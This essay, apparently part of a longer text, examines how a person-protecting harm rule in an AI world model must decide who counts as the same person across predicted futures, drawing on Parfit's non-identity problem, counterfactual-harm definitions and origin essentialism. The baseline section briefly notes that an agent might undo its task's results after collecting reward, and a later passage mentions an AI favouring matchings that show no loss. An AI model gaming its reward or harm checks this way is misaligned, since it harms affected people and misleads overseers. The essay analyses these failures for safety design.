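# Matching the same person across predicted futures in an AI's world model

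## What a rule that protects persons has to compare

An AI system that plans ahead needs a world model, the part of the system that predicts what would follow from each act open to it. When those acts affect people, the predictions will include how long people live, how healthy they are, and how well their lives go. A person-indexed prohibition is a safety rule that works directly on these predictions. It forbids any act that would make some particular person worse off, regardless of the act's effect on totals or averages.

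Suppose an act would give a thousand people a slightly better year and blind one woman. A rule that maximises total welfare may well permit it, since enough small gains outweigh one large loss. A person-indexed prohibition rules it out because the act makes somebody's life go worse.

A rule that protects persons has to measure a person's loss against how things would otherwise have gone for her. Comparing her with how she was last year wouldn't work, since people age and fall ill without anyone causing it. So the rule has to compare the predicted future the act would bring about with a predicted baseline future, such as the one in which the AI does nothing. It also needs a matching rule, which says which person in one future, if any, counts as a given person in the other. Hardly anybody would notice that a matching rule is being used for a woman who is already alive, but for people not yet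 conceived the result depends almost entirely on it, because almost any act changes who those people will be.

### The general form

Write F₀ for the baseline future and Fₐ for the future that act *a* would bring about. Let u₀(p) be the welfare of person p in F₀, and uₐ(q) the welfare of person q in Fₐ. A matching rule M is a set of pairs (p, q), each of which pairs someone in F₀ with whoever counts as the same person in Fₐ. The prohibition blocks *a* if at least one pair in M satisfies

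u₀(p) − uₐ(q) > δ

The threshold δ keeps the rule from blocking an act over a loss as small as an extra minute in a queue. At δ = 0, the rule is the literal "leave no person worse off". The left-hand side contains no term for anyone else, so a gain to a third party cannot offset the person's loss.

Two engineers can agree exactly on both predictions but disagree about M, and so disagree about whether the AI may act. A bad choice of M produces two kinds of error: missed harms, which are wrongs the prohibition doesn't count, and false harms, which are innocent acts it counts as wrongs. The formula also doesn't cover unmatched people, those in one future whom M pairs with nobody in the other.

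### The baseline future

On the counterfactual comparative account in philosophy, an act harms a person if and only if she would have been better off had the agent not performed it. *Counterfactual harm* (2022) applies this account to machine learning and measures the loss against a chosen default action or policy, which isn't always doing nothing. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) defines a similar gap within the AI's internal model, as the expected gain in utility had the AI taken a default decision instead, so a system that uses this measure can detect only the harm that its model represents.

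The choice of default has received most attention in research on side effects, where researchers look for ways to penalise an agent for needless changes to its surroundings. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) points out that this research uses the default, or baseline, as a reference point for constraining behaviour, not as a standard of good performance. F₀ therefore need not be a good future. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (2018) distinguishes three candidates for the baseline, and each affects matching in ways that side-effects researchers had no reason to consider.

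The starting-state baseline is the world as it was when the agent began. It counts changes that would have happened anyway as the agent's effects. According to *Low impact agency* (2023), this gives the agent a reason to force the world back to how it was. A person-indexed prohibition also can't use this baseline to match anyone born after the agent began, because they aren't in the starting state.

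The inaction baseline is what would have happened had the agent done nothing from the start. *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (2021) objects that doing nothing is not always safe, and that an agent may undo the results of its own task after collecting the reward, to get closer to the baseline. This could harm people in the model. If a child exists only because of something the agent did earlier, returning to the baseline would mean a world without that child.

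The stepwise inaction baseline replaces only the agent's latest action with inaction. This removes the incentive to undo the effects of earlier actions, and anyone conceived before the latest step is present in both branches. To detect injuries that occur later, the 2018 paper runs both branches forward with the agent idle, but any run long enough to detect an injury to the next generation will also include births.

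*SafeLife 1.0* (2019), which introduces a test environment with chaotic dynamics, accounts for chance by using a distribution of futures as the baseline and drawing samples from it. Two samples of a human future in which the AI does nothing would presumably contain different newborns, so the matching problem arises even within the baseline. A single future is enough to show the problem in its simplest form, so F₀ here is one future in which the AI does nothing from the moment of choice on.

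### Why the living are easy to match

Both futures start from the same present, so the world model can give every living person an identifier at the moment of choice and carry it into each prediction. Within each future, the identifier stays with the same person through ordinary bodily continuity. The woman who goes blind in Fₐ and the woman who keeps her sight in F₀ share an identifier because they were one woman until the futures diverged.

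A view in metaphysics works the same way. According to *Transworld Identity* (2006) in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, some philosophers hold that a playwright in another possible world is Bertrand Russell if his life has an early stage exactly like a stage of Russell's actual life and develops continuously from there. As a complete theory this runs into trouble, since it seems too much to demand that Russell have exactly the same early history in every world in which he exists. An AI that compares two acts can ignore that trouble, because its two futures share their entire past. The method even covers a child already in the womb. (One oddity: an embryo might split into twins in one future and not in the other, which leaves one person to match with two.)

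Someone conceived after the choice has no stage of life that the predicted futures share, because the futures had already diverged when her life began. There is therefore no identifier for her to carry forward from before the choice into each future.

### The time of conception

The same child usually does not exist in both futures. The philosopher Derek Parfit's *Energy Policy and the Further Future* illustrates this with two cases. In the first, a lazy technician fails to check a tank of buried nuclear waste, and two centuries later leaked radiation kills and injures thousands. Parfit assumes that the same people would have been born if the technician had checked the tank. They would then have escaped the catastrophe, so his choice was worse for them.

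In the second case a community chooses between two energy policies, the Safe Policy and the Risky Policy. The Risky Policy gives a somewhat higher standard of living for two centuries but then causes a similar catastrophe. The choice changes who is born, because under different policies people marry different partners and, even within the same marriages, conceive at different times. After two centuries, Parfit argues, nobody alive under one policy would have existed under the other. The victims have lives worth living and would never have existed under the Safe Policy, so the Risky Policy is worse for no one, even though it kills thousands.

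The argument rests on a claim about conception from Parfit's *The Non-Identity Problem* (1984), an excerpt from *Reasons and Persons*. Each of us grew from one egg and one sperm. Had your parents conceived even a few seconds earlier or later, the child would almost certainly have grown from a different sperm. Parfit leaves open whether that child would have been you and relies on the weaker claim that a person not conceived within a month of the actual time would in fact never have existed. This is true on the view that a person could only have come from her actual pair of cells. Parfit thinks that people who reject that view should accept the claim too. They may say that Plato could have had other parents, provided that some other couple had a son who wrote *The Republic*, but they will admit that no other couple would in fact have had such a son.

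Parfit's uncontroversial version of the claim covers only differences of more than a month in the time of conception. A delay of an hour will often leave the egg the same but change the sperm, and an AI's matching rule has to cover that case too.

Parfit named this puzzle the non-identity problem and illustrated it with a smaller example. A girl of fourteen has a child and gives him a bad start in life. If she had waited several years, she would have had a different child and given that child a better start. It seems clear that she should have waited, yet her decision was not worse for the child she has, who would otherwise not exist. The problem is to say what is wrong with an act that changes who is born when it seems to make nobody worse off.

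One reply is that the decision was worse for "her child". Parfit answers that the phrase has two senses. In the *de re* sense, it refers to a particular individual, the boy she actually has, and the decision was not worse for him. In the *de dicto* sense, it refers to whoever fits the description, which is one boy if she has him now and a different child if she waits. The decision is worse for her child in this second sense, but no particular person has lost anything. Parfit illustrates the distinction with a general who always makes his side the winning side, either by winning battles or by changing sides whenever he is about to lose.

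The distinction matters when a rule has to apply it, as Parfit's example of two medical programmes shows. There is money for only one. The first would test pregnant women for a condition that would disable the child, and treat it. The second would test women who plan to conceive for a condition that disappears within two months, and warn them to wait. Either would mean a thousand fewer disabled children a year. If the planners cancel the first programme, a thousand children are born disabled each year who would otherwise have been healthy. If they cancel the second, the thousand children born disabled would not otherwise have been healthy, because waiting would have produced different children. If "person" in a prohibition is read *de re*, cancelling the first programme therefore counts as a thousand losses a year and cancelling the second counts as none. Parfit was inclined to think the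 programmes equally worthwhile, though he knew people who disagreed.

He concluded that this part of morality is not fundamentally about effects on particular people. If the same number of people will live either way, he proposed, it is worse if those who live are worse off than those who would have lived. One could build an AI on that principle, but the principle no longer protects persons individually, and it has to be extended to cover futures with different numbers of people. The most familiar extension is to maximise total welfare. According to *The Nonidentity Problem* in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, this can require existing people to bear grave losses so that many additional people may live. Anyone who wants to rule that out has a reason to keep the person-indexed form and look for a better M.

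### What to do with unmatched people

Unmatched people fall into two groups, those who would live only if the AI acts and those who would live only if it does not. Even a permissive one-to-one matching rule will usually leave some people unmatched, because two futures will rarely contain the same number of people. The designer has to decide how the prohibition applies to unmatched people.

The rule could ignore people who exist in only one of the predicted futures. *The Time Relative Account of Interests* gives a respectable argument for this: causing someone to exist can be good or bad for him, but not better or worse, since in the alternative there is nobody for whom never existing would be better or worse. A rule against making people worse off therefore doesn't count against creating anyone. The same text accepts other moral reasons, including impersonal ones, so it does not recommend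 relying on this rule alone. If M pairs only identical individuals, this option permits the Risky Policy. It also permits creating someone whose life is nothing but pain, which seems to me far harder to accept.

The rule could give the missing side of the comparison a default value v. For a person who lives only if the AI acts, the test becomes v − uₐ(q) > δ. If v is zero, the level of a life barely worth living, the rule blocks the creation of lives well below that level but still permits the Risky Policy. If v is higher, the rule resembles the threshold accounts of harm that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes, on which creating a child below some normal quality of life harms the child, and somebody has to decide what is normal. A high v could also count harmless acts as harms. Parfit imagines a second girl of fourteen, who will be sterile within a year and can never give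 any child a better start than she can give this one. He sees no objection to her having the child, provided that it is not worse for other people, but with a high enough v the rule would count the birth as a harm to the child. People who live only in the baseline future need separate treatment, because applying v = 0 to them would count the prevention of almost any good life as a harm.

The prohibition could instead block any act that leaves someone unmatched. Combined with a strict matching rule, this seemingly cautious choice would forbid almost everything except doing nothing, for reasons similar to those in a philosophical argument that constraints against harm forbid nearly every act.

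### Acting at scale

How many people an act leaves unmatched depends on how far its effects spread. In *The Paralysis Argument*, MacAskill and Mogensen (2019) borrow an example from the philosopher Hilary Greaves in which a car on the road slightly slows down or speeds up many other people's journeys, and some of those people will conceive a child that day. A typical ejaculation contains some 200 million sperm, and MacAskill and Mogensen think a difference of a few milliseconds is likely to affect which one fertilises the egg.

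Their estimate of how much disturbance it takes to alter a conception looks too high. They assume that the average person has one child in a lifetime, and say that an act has probably altered a conception once it has affected 700,000 person-days. But a lifetime of eighty years is only about 29,000 days, so on their assumption, affecting about 29,000 person-days should alter one conception on average. A system that disturbs one day for a million people, say by rerouting a city's traffic, would then alter between 17 and 34 conceptions, depending on how often both parents are among the million. A system that sets electricity prices or delivery times for a continent would alter far more.

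The effect also grows over time, because these children disturb other people's days and have children of their own. Parfit compares the spread to ripples in a pool, and mentions the British miners' strike of 1974, which made television close down an hour early and so changed the timing of thousands of conceptions. Pummer, in *Future Suffering and the Non-Identity Problem*, gives the modern example of a widespread policy of cutting carbon emissions, under which the trillions of people who live from two centuries on would all be different people from those who would have lived under business as usual. *Infinite utility* (2021) takes it as plausible that any two futures eventually have no individuals in common.

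This casts some doubt on Parfit's own contrast. A technician who stays to check the tank drives home later, in different traffic, and the effects of that change have two centuries to spread. The victims of his laziness may well owe their existence to it. If so, the technician is in the same position as the community that chose the Risky Policy, and future victims can be matched *de re* in fewer cases than it first appears.

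Parfit had a sensible answer for human purposes. He wrote that very many of our choices affect who will live, but that mostly we cannot predict how, and in those cases we can treat the choice as if the same people would exist either way. An AI cannot simply adopt this advice, because treating different people as if they were the same requires a way to pair them, which the advice doesn't provide. *Infinite utility* pairs people born at the same time in the two futures, which is one of several possible methods.

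### Ana, Bea and Cleo

The possibilities give different results even in a small example. Three women, Ana, Bea and Cleo, will each have a first child next year, whether or not the AI acts. The act would shift every conception by an hour. The threshold δ is 10, and the AI predicts the children's welfare as follows.

| | Baseline future | If the AI acts |
|---|---|---|
| Ana's first child | 80 | 50 |
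| Bea's first child | 60 | 60 |
| Cleo's first child | 40 | 70 |

Both columns add up to 180, so a rule about totals or averages doesn't forbid the act. Whether a person-indexed prohibition forbids it depends on how M matches people across the two futures. An origin rule pairs people who come from the same egg and sperm, in line with Saul Kripke's argument that a person could not have had a different origin. A similarity rule pairs the people who most resemble each other in chosen respects. It has roots in counterpart theory, which holds that nobody exists in more than one possible world but each of us has similar counterparts in others. A role rule reads the prohibition *de dicto* and pairs whoever fits the same description in each future, such as "Ana's first child". These three matching rules give different verdicts on the act from the same six numbers.

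## Formal definitions of harm that take the person as given

Computer scientists have written several definitions of harm that a machine can calculate. Each definition in this section starts with a person the modeller has already picked out, such as a patient, a driver or a user, and compares how that person fares under different acts. None contains a matching rule. In the case of Ana's first child, picking out the person is the hard part, so it matters where in the mathematics this happens.

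### Structural causal models

Most of these definitions rely on a structural causal model, a set of equations for how some things in the world depend on others. Its background variables stand for influences the model doesn't explain, such as a patient's genes. The other variables, such as whether the patient recovers, get their values from equations called mechanisms. Each mechanism computes one variable's value from that variable's direct causes and its background variable. Once every background variable has a value, the mechanisms determine all the other variables.

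To represent an act, the modeller replaces one mechanism with a constant. Setting "treatment" to "none" cuts the treatment off from whatever normally decides it and leaves the other mechanisms as they were. If a patient took a drug and died, the model can then estimate what would have happened without the drug, in three steps:

1. Infer the background variables from what actually happened.
2. Change the act, here by setting the treatment to "none".
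3. Recompute the outcome with the inferred background values.

### Two treatments with the same recovery rate

In *Counterfactual harm*, Richens, Beard and Thompson apply these steps to a disease that kills half of untreated patients. Treatment 1 cures 60% of patients and does nothing for the other 40%, half of whom recover anyway. Treatment 2 cures 80% and kills 20%. Both treatments have an 80% recovery rate, but doctors would favour treatment 1 because it never kills anyone who would have lived without it.

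The model describes a patient by three independent background variables: whether she is robust, meaning she recovers without treatment (probability 0.5), whether she is resistant to treatment 1 (0.4), and whether she is allergic to treatment 2 (0.2). She recovers on treatment 1 if she is robust or is not resistant to it, and on treatment 2 if she is not allergic to it.

If she took treatment 2 and died, she must have been allergic. Her death doesn't change the 0.5 probability that she was robust. Without treatment, she would have lived if she was robust, so her chance of survival would have been 0.5. Since 20% of patients die on treatment 2, the probability that it kills someone who would have lived untreated is 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1. A patient who dies on treatment 1 must have been resistant and not robust, so she would have died anyway, and the harm of treatment 1 is 0.

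In general, the harm of an act *a* in context x with outcome y, measured against a default act ā, is

h(a, x, y) = Σ P(Y_ā = y* | a, x, y) · max{0, U(ā, x, y*) − U(a, x, y)}

The sum runs over every outcome y* that the default act might have had. P is the probability computed in the three steps, and U is the person's utility. The maximum keeps only the cases in which she would have been better off under the default act, so a possible gain cannot cancel a possible loss.

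Richens and colleagues prove that the difference in expected utility between an act and the default equals the act's expected benefit minus its expected harm. An agent that maximises expected utility will therefore accept any amount of extra harm for an equal amount of extra benefit. To prevent this, they propose subtracting λ times the harm from the utility, where λ sets how averse the agent is to causing harm. They call an act strictly harmful if some other act has at least as much expected utility and less expected harm, and they prove that maximising the penalised utility never leads to a strictly harmful act in any environment.

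Another of their theorems covers objectives that depend only on acts, contexts and outcomes, such as ordinary reward functions and scores from human feedback. If the person's utility depends to some degree on outcomes, then for every such objective there is some change of environment after which maximising it can lead to strictly harmful acts, even if the agent retrains. The theorem doesn't show that such a change is likely, but it does mean that rewarding good outcomes alone cannot guarantee that the agent avoids harm. The agent has to work out what would have happened to the same person, so it needs some way to tell who counts as the same person.

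Their penalty is milder than a person-indexed prohibition, because a large enough benefit can still outweigh a harm. In a model of the antipsychotic drug aripiprazole, raising λ from 0 to 100 lowers the best daily dose from 19.3 to 17.3 milligrams. It is possible to cut the expected harm by 90% while losing only 2% of the treatment's effect. These results compare the same patients at different doses.

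### Same person, same background

In the treatment example, "the same patient" means the same values of the three background variables. There are eight possible combinations, and two patients with the same combination are interchangeable in the calculation. This works because the treatment cannot change whether a patient is robust, resistant or allergic, which is settled beforehand. The context x, which might include the patient's medical history, is also settled before the act and contains only variables that the act does not influence.

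*Controlling Counterfactual Harm in Decision Support Systems Based on Prediction Sets* (Straitouri, Thejaswi and Gomez Rodriguez, 2024) studies software that gives a human expert a shortlist of answers and makes her choose from it. The software causes harm if she would have answered correctly on her own but answers incorrectly with the shortlist. One background variable represents the expert's individual characteristics, and holding it fixed makes it possible to compare "the same expert" with and without the software.

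Straitouri and colleagues start from what the expert does alone and ask what she would do with the software, whereas Richens and colleagues start from the result of the act and ask what would have happened under the default. The average harm is the same for an expert who exists either way, but it may differ when the act affects who is born. A calculation that starts from the people who exist if the AI acts omits anyone who would exist only if it doesn't, and one that starts from the default omits anyone who would exist only if the AI acts.

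Background variables cannot identify a child who has not yet been conceived. Ana's body and habits at the moment of choice can be background variables because they precede the AI's act, but the sperm that fertilises the egg cannot, because the act helps determine which one it is. With the same background and an hour's delay, the model still contains the same Ana but produces a different child.

Even for living patients, data cannot show which outcome with a drug pairs with which outcome without it, because nobody can both take the drug and not take it. Sawant and Stensrud (2025), in *Counterfactual Harm: A Counter-argument*, show this with an invented trial for latent tuberculosis. Without treatment, a sixth of patients die and the rest keep the latent infection. On strong antibiotics, half recover with side effects and half develop a highly drug-resistant form, which is worse than the latent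 infection but better than death. The trial's results don't show what happens on the drug to the patients who would have died untreated. If they all develop the resistant form, two-thirds of patients gain from the drug. If they all recover, only half do.

Sawant and Stensrud also show that comparisons of this kind can form a cycle. In the tuberculosis example, at least half of patients do better on strong antibiotics than on no treatment, and at least half do better on a weaker drug than on the strong one, yet at least two-thirds do worse on the weaker drug than on no treatment. These comparisons count the patients who do worse but don't account for the size of each loss. The formula of Richens and colleagues does, and on the example's utility scale, expected gains and losses cancel exactly in all three comparisons.

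Sawant and Stensrud prefer to define a treatment as harmful if it lowers average utility. Comparing averages doesn't require matching people across futures, so births cause no difficulty. But like any rule about averages, this definition would permit the act that affects Ana, Bea and Cleo.

Counterfactual fairness, a standard that Kusner and colleagues proposed in 2017, runs into a similar difficulty with a living person. A decision about a job applicant is fair by this standard if it would give the same utility had he belonged to another group, such as another race. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* defines a fairness gap as the difference between the two expected utilities in the AI's own model. The calculation keeps the applicant's background variables but changes his race and everything the model represents as an effect of race. Critics such as the legal scholar Issa Kohler-Hausmann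 doubt that anyone can change a person's race and leave the rest of the person intact, because race is bound up with how others have treated him all his life. If they are right, the calculation may compare the applicant with somebody else. This doubt applies less to a drug trial, since the patient's life up to the first dose is the same either way.

### A default utility

Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022), in *A Causal Analysis of Harm*, measure harm against a default level of utility in place of a default act. Their causal utility model consists of a causal model with an outcome variable O, a function u that gives each outcome a utility between 0 and 1, and a default utility d on the same scale. An act that leads to outcome o harms a person if it meets two conditions:

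- u(o) < d, so the outcome is below the default.
- There is an alternative act such that choosing the first act over the alternative causes o instead of some better outcome o′, with u(o) < u(o′).

The default d separates harming someone from failing to benefit him. If a customer leaves no tip, the waiter would have been better off with one. In the United States, where waiters depend on tips, Beckers and colleagues set d at the utility of receiving a tip, so the customer harms the waiter. In a European country where nobody expects a tip, d is lower and there is no harm. Beckers and colleagues give no general recipe for choosing d, and see it as an advantage that people can express disagreements about a case as different values of d.

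The word "causes" in the second condition has a technical meaning that allows the modeller to hold some variables at their actual values while changing the act. Suppose a self-driving car swerves into a fence to avoid a stationary car, and the driver suffers an injury with utility 0.5. A collision would have been worse, with utility 0. But if the modeller holds fixed that no collision took place, the driver would have been unhurt without the swerve, so with d at 1 the swerve harms him. A third condition reserves the term "strict harm" for cases in which the alternative would not in fact have led to something worse, which excludes the swerve.

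Richens and colleagues object that holding variables fixed leads one to find harm where there is none. In their example, an officer leaves a soldier to drown, and an enemy sharpshooter kills the soldier. A second sharpshooter would have killed the soldier if the officer had attempted a rescue. If one holds fixed that the second sharpshooter did not fire, the officer's choice counts as a harm, although the soldier would have died either way. For Ana's child, one can apply both conditions without holding anything fixed.

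### A child who exists in only one future

If the AI acts, Ana's first child, Eli, has a welfare of 50, or 0.5 on the scale from 0 to 1. In the baseline future, her first child grows from a different sperm and has a welfare of 0.8.

The result depends on which outcome variable the modeller chooses. "The welfare of Ana's first child" has a value in both futures, so the formula of Richens and colleagues gives a harm of 0.8 − 0.5 = 0.3. A modeller who chooses this variable has adopted a role rule, possibly without noticing.

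If the outcome variable is Eli's welfare, it has no value in the baseline future. A causal model needs one, because each mechanism must return a value for every possible input. The modeller must therefore add "never exists" to the list of outcomes and define u for it. The default utility d determines whether 0.5 is low enough to count as harm, but it does not automatically supply the utility of never existing. The second condition still requires a better outcome for Eli under some alternative.

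With d at 0, 0.5 and 0.9, the definition of Beckers and colleagues gives these verdicts on whether the act harms Ana's first child:

| How the model fills the baseline | d = 0 | d = 0.5 | d = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eli never exists, with utility 0 | no harm | no harm | no harm |
| Eli never exists, with utility d | no harm | no harm | harm |
| Ana's first child has 0.8 | no harm | no harm | harm |

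At d = 0, nobody can suffer harm, not even the woman whom the AI blinds, because no utility is below 0. At d = 0.5, Eli does not meet the first condition, because his utility of 0.5 is not below the default, but he would meet it at any higher default. At d = 0.9, whether he is harmed depends on the utility assigned to the baseline, in which he never exists. If that utility is 0, then existing at 0.5 is an improvement, and the second condition fails.

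The last two rows give the same verdict on Eli but different verdicts on the other children. Cleo's first child has utility 0.7 if the AI acts and 0.4 in the baseline. If the variable is "Cleo's first child", the act is an improvement and harms nobody. But if each child's alternative is never to exist, with utility 0.9, the act harms the children of all three women. By the same definition, inaction harms the baseline children, because their utilities are 0.8, 0.6 and 0.4, all below 0.9. A prohibition that applied this definition to every option, including inaction, would leave the AI no permitted option.

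If never existing has a utility of 0, preventing almost any good life is again a harm. With d at 0.5, the act harms all three baseline children, who are never born, and any other act that shifted the three conceptions would harm them too. If never existing has utility d, preventing a birth is never a harm, because a harm requires a utility below d. Which births the AI may cause or prevent therefore depends largely on the utility of never existing, which neither team specifies.

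Beckers and colleagues cite two papers on the non-identity problem but don't discuss the problem themselves. One of the papers is by the philosopher Thomas Bontly, and they describe their definition of harm as close to his. Their only remark about future people is that debates over how much to discount the utility of future generations could inform debates about harm.

The definition can, however, compare two acts that produce the same child, provided that the model includes both. In one of their examples, Veronica breaks Betty's arm while pulling her out of a river. Whether Veronica harmed Betty depends on d and on whether the model includes a way of rescuing her without breaking her arm. Similarly, suppose the AI has another act available that would lead to the same conception and give Eli a life with utility 0.7. If d is 0.9, choosing the act that gives him 0.5 harms Eli, and no one has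 to assign a utility to his never existing.

The philosopher Elizabeth Harman defends a non-comparative account, on which one harms a person by causing him a bad state such as pain, disease or disability, whatever state he would otherwise have been in. This account could count an injury to Eli as a harm without a rule for matching him across futures. Richens and colleagues reject it because a thief who takes half of someone's lottery winnings harms him, although having half a jackpot is hardly a bad state. Their objection works well for a winner who exists in both futures, but it doesn't show how a comparative definition should treat a child who doesn't exist in one of them.

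### Later definitions and the AI's own model

Two definitions from 2026 also assume that the person already exists. *Counterfactually Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) defines harm for systems that learn by trial and error. It compares two actions, the first of which is better on average. The first action harms an individual at a given time step if it leaves her with a worse outcome than the second would have. The harm rate is the proportion of individuals in the same current state who are harmed in this way, so an individual must have a current state before the system acts.

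*Owner-Harm* (2026) defines harm to an AI agent's owner, meaning the person or organisation that deploys it. The agent harms its owner if its actions leave the owner with lower utility than before. This definition doesn't require a second future for comparison, but it does require the owner to have a utility at the start, which a child not yet conceived does not have.

*The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* concerns what an outside observer can learn about the harm an AI expects to cause. Let Y₀ be a person's result under a default decision and Y₁ her result under the decision the AI is considering, with 1 for a good result and 0 for a bad one. The harm is the average of max{0, Y₀ − Y₁} in the AI's model, which equals the probability in that model that the person would do well under the default and badly under the other decision.

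An observer usually cannot work this number out, even if the AI's forecasts for each decision are perfectly accurate. In the treatment example, half of patients recover without treatment and 80% recover with either drug. From these figures alone, the harm of each drug could be anywhere from 0 to 0.2, depending on which untreated patients the model links with which treated ones. (The limits printed in the paper's theorem appear to belong to another quantity, the probability that the person does well under both decisions. They would put the harm of each drug at 0.3 or more, while the model of Richens and colleagues gives 0 and 0.1.)

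Auditors of an AI with a person-indexed prohibition would face the same difficulty with next year's births. Even if the AI correctly forecast how Ana's first child would fare under each act, the auditors could not tell from those forecasts whether the AI treats the children in the two futures as the same person when it estimates harm.

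## Matching by biological origin: the delayed conception

The most obvious way to decide whether Ana's first child is the same person in both futures is to compare biological origins. The act that affects Ana, Bea and Cleo changes the conditions in which their children grow up, but it also delays conception by an hour, so a different sperm almost certainly fertilizes the egg. Under an origin rule, Ana therefore has a different child in each future.

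### The rule and its two halves

The origin rule puts a pair (p, q) in M if and only if p and q grew from the same egg and the same sperm. "The same" means the very same cells, and not just cells with the same genes. The rule combines two claims about gametes, the egg and sperm from which someone grows:

- **Necessity:** a person could not have come from other gametes, so the rule never pairs people whose gametes differ.
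- **Sufficiency:** the same gametes always give the same person, so the rule pairs p with q whenever the same egg and sperm meet in both futures.

If necessity is false, M leaves out pairs it should contain, and the prohibition misses harms. If sufficiency is false, M contains pairs it shouldn't, and the prohibition can count something as a harm when it isn't one.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy separates two senses of "criterion of identity". In the metaphysical sense, it is a set of necessary and sufficient conditions for A to be B. In the epistemological sense, it is a way of telling whether A is B. Philosophers who defend the origin view offer a criterion in the metaphysical sense. An AI also needs one in the epistemological sense, because it has to fill in M before it acts.

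### Kripke's argument for necessity

The classic case for necessity is in Saul Kripke's *Naming and Necessity*, the text of lectures he gave in 1970. Kripke asks whether Queen Elizabeth II could have been the daughter of Mr and Mrs Truman. A newspaper could announce without contradiction that she was, but that only concerns what people might find out. Kripke then supposes that she did come from the parents everyone thinks she came from, and asks whether the same woman could have come from the Trumans instead. The Trumans might have had a daughter who looked just like her and even became Queen, but Kripke thinks this daughter would have been a different woman.

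Kripke relies on the idea that possibilities branch from actual history. When we ask what might have happened to someone, we ordinarily take the history of the world up to some time and imagine it going differently from there. The Queen could have become a pauper because her life could have gone differently after it began. Vance, in *Origin Essentialism*, compares a life's possibilities to a tree whose branches all trace back to the same starting point. Kripke allows the branching to begin slightly before the person exists. He says that he might have been deformed if something had damaged the fertilised egg he grew from, although he presumably did not exist yet. Ana's two possible children, however, would grow from different fertilised eggs.

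In a footnote, Kripke adds what he calls "something like proof". It concerns a table B, made from one block of wood, and a second block that nobody has used:

1. Suppose that someone makes B from the first block and also makes a table D from the second.
2. B and D are then two different tables.
3. Things that are different could not have been identical.
4. So D would not have been B even if nobody had made a table from the first block.

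Vance gives a version for people, with two fertilised eggs in place of the blocks. If you could have come from either egg, it would be possible for both to develop and for both resulting people to be you, which is absurd.

The argument has a gap. Step 4 shows only that D could not have been B. To conclude that no table from the second block could have been B, one must also assume that any table from that block would have been D. That assumption is a sufficiency claim, so the proof of necessity depends on the other half of the rule. Cooper reports in *How Might I Have Been?* that philosophers have built fuller versions of the proof and that others have found problems with them. She says that without a satisfactory proof, people accept the doctrine because it seems right to them.

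More importantly for Ana, Kripke says that the argument applies only if making one table does not affect the possibility of making the other. With an hour's delay, the egg is the same and only one of the two possible sperm can fertilize it, so no future can contain both children and step 1 is unavailable. The argument can cover a delay of a month or more, when the eggs differ too, because both eggs could in principle develop. Parfit drew his cautious line at roughly this point. Kripke's appeal to intuition doesn't clearly cover an hour's delay either, since he asks about a person from "a totally different sperm and egg".

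### Twins, burgers and single atoms

Identical twins show that coming from the same egg and sperm isn't sufficient for being the same person. The egg and sperm form one embryo, which splits and grows into two people. Suppose that one twin will have welfare of 80 and the other 40, both in the baseline future and if the AI acts. If the twins with equal welfare are matched across the two futures, neither loses anything. If they are matched the other way, one twin loses 40. The origin rule doesn't determine which pairing is correct. If the embryo split before the AI chooses whether to act, the AI can track each twin separately. Otherwise the designer has to supply a tie-breaker, and should not leave the choice to an AI that scores better when it finds no loss.

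Reused matter is also a problem for sufficiency. Vance imagines an embryo that sheds atoms as it grows. By coincidence, the atoms of the original fertilised egg come together again in exactly the same arrangement, and a second child grows from them. If atoms determine origin, both children have the same origin. Cooper adds that defining origin by atoms also makes necessity too strict. The atoms in a sperm come mostly from food, so on that view a father who had eaten different food would have had a different child. A designer can avoid both results by tracking the history of cells rather than their atoms.

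Slight differences in origin raise a problem that is harder to solve, which philosophers call the problem of tolerance. It seems that you could have grown from a fertilised egg that differed from yours by a single atom. But if changing one atom never changes who grows from the egg, a long enough series of such changes leads to an egg that shares no matter with yours, and since identity is transitive, the person who grows from it would also be you. Cooper thinks this problem defeats every version of the origin view for organisms.

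This problem is less serious for an AI that compares only two futures, because the AI never has to follow the whole series and its designer can pick an arbitrary cut-off. The problem returns when the AI compares several acts, since a child under act *a* may then match a child under act *b*, who matches a child under act *c*, although the first and last children do not match.

The position of the cut-off also matters in a fertility clinic. If the rule requires exactly the same genes, an AI that introduced a harmful mutation into an embryo would have created a new person, who has lost nothing. In *Anti-Essentialism, Modal Relativity, and Alternative Material-Origin Counterfactuals*, Janssen-Lauret (2021) describes the general difficulty that if your origin includes your exact DNA, nobody can harm you by giving you the DNA you have. She cites John Burgess, who allows that Aristotle might have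 had haemophilia if a cosmic ray had struck the egg and caused a mutation. A rule that follows the egg through the mutation is consistent with Burgess's view, and under it the damage counts as a loss.

Following cells has its own difficulties. *An Identity Crisis in Philosophy* starts from a technique in which a doctor injects a single sperm into an egg with a syringe. If identity depends on causal origin, it is hard to say why the sperm should matter and the syringe should not. The paper then describes a technician who moves one sperm's genetic material into a second, emptied sperm from the same man and fertilises the egg with it. Intuitively this produces the same embryo as the first sperm would have, because the second sperm is only a vehicle. Following the DNA molecules instead of the whole cell would deal with this case, but the paper argues that one could swap a chromosome for an exact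 copy without changing who the embryo is. It concludes that nobody has adequately defended the doctrine, not that the doctrine is false. A designer can stipulate what to follow, but the rule then rests more on that decision than on any discovery about persons.

### "If she had been born a boy"

In ordinary speech, people seem to talk as if a person's origin were not necessary at all. Janssen-Lauret quotes a regional newspaper's claim that Lady Glenconner would have inherited a 27,000-acre estate had she been born a boy. A boy would ordinarily have grown from a different sperm, one with a Y chromosome. On the origin view, the newspaper described something impossible, yet readers easily understand it.

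Kripke discussed a parallel case, in which someone says that a wooden lectern could have been made of ice. He replied that the speaker really means a different lectern that looks the same and stands in the same place. By his reasoning, a speaker who imagines a male Lady Glenconner is thinking of somebody else in her position.

Janssen-Lauret tests this reply on herself. Mutations in four genes give her migraines, and she says she would have been better off without them. She knows she has migraines, so she hasn't confused what is possible with what might turn out to be true. She also means the claim literally, and about herself rather than another woman who resembles her. Kripke had argued against counterpart theory that Hubert Humphrey, who lost a presidential election, could not care less whether someone like him would have won. Janssen-Lauret uses the same argument against Kripke.

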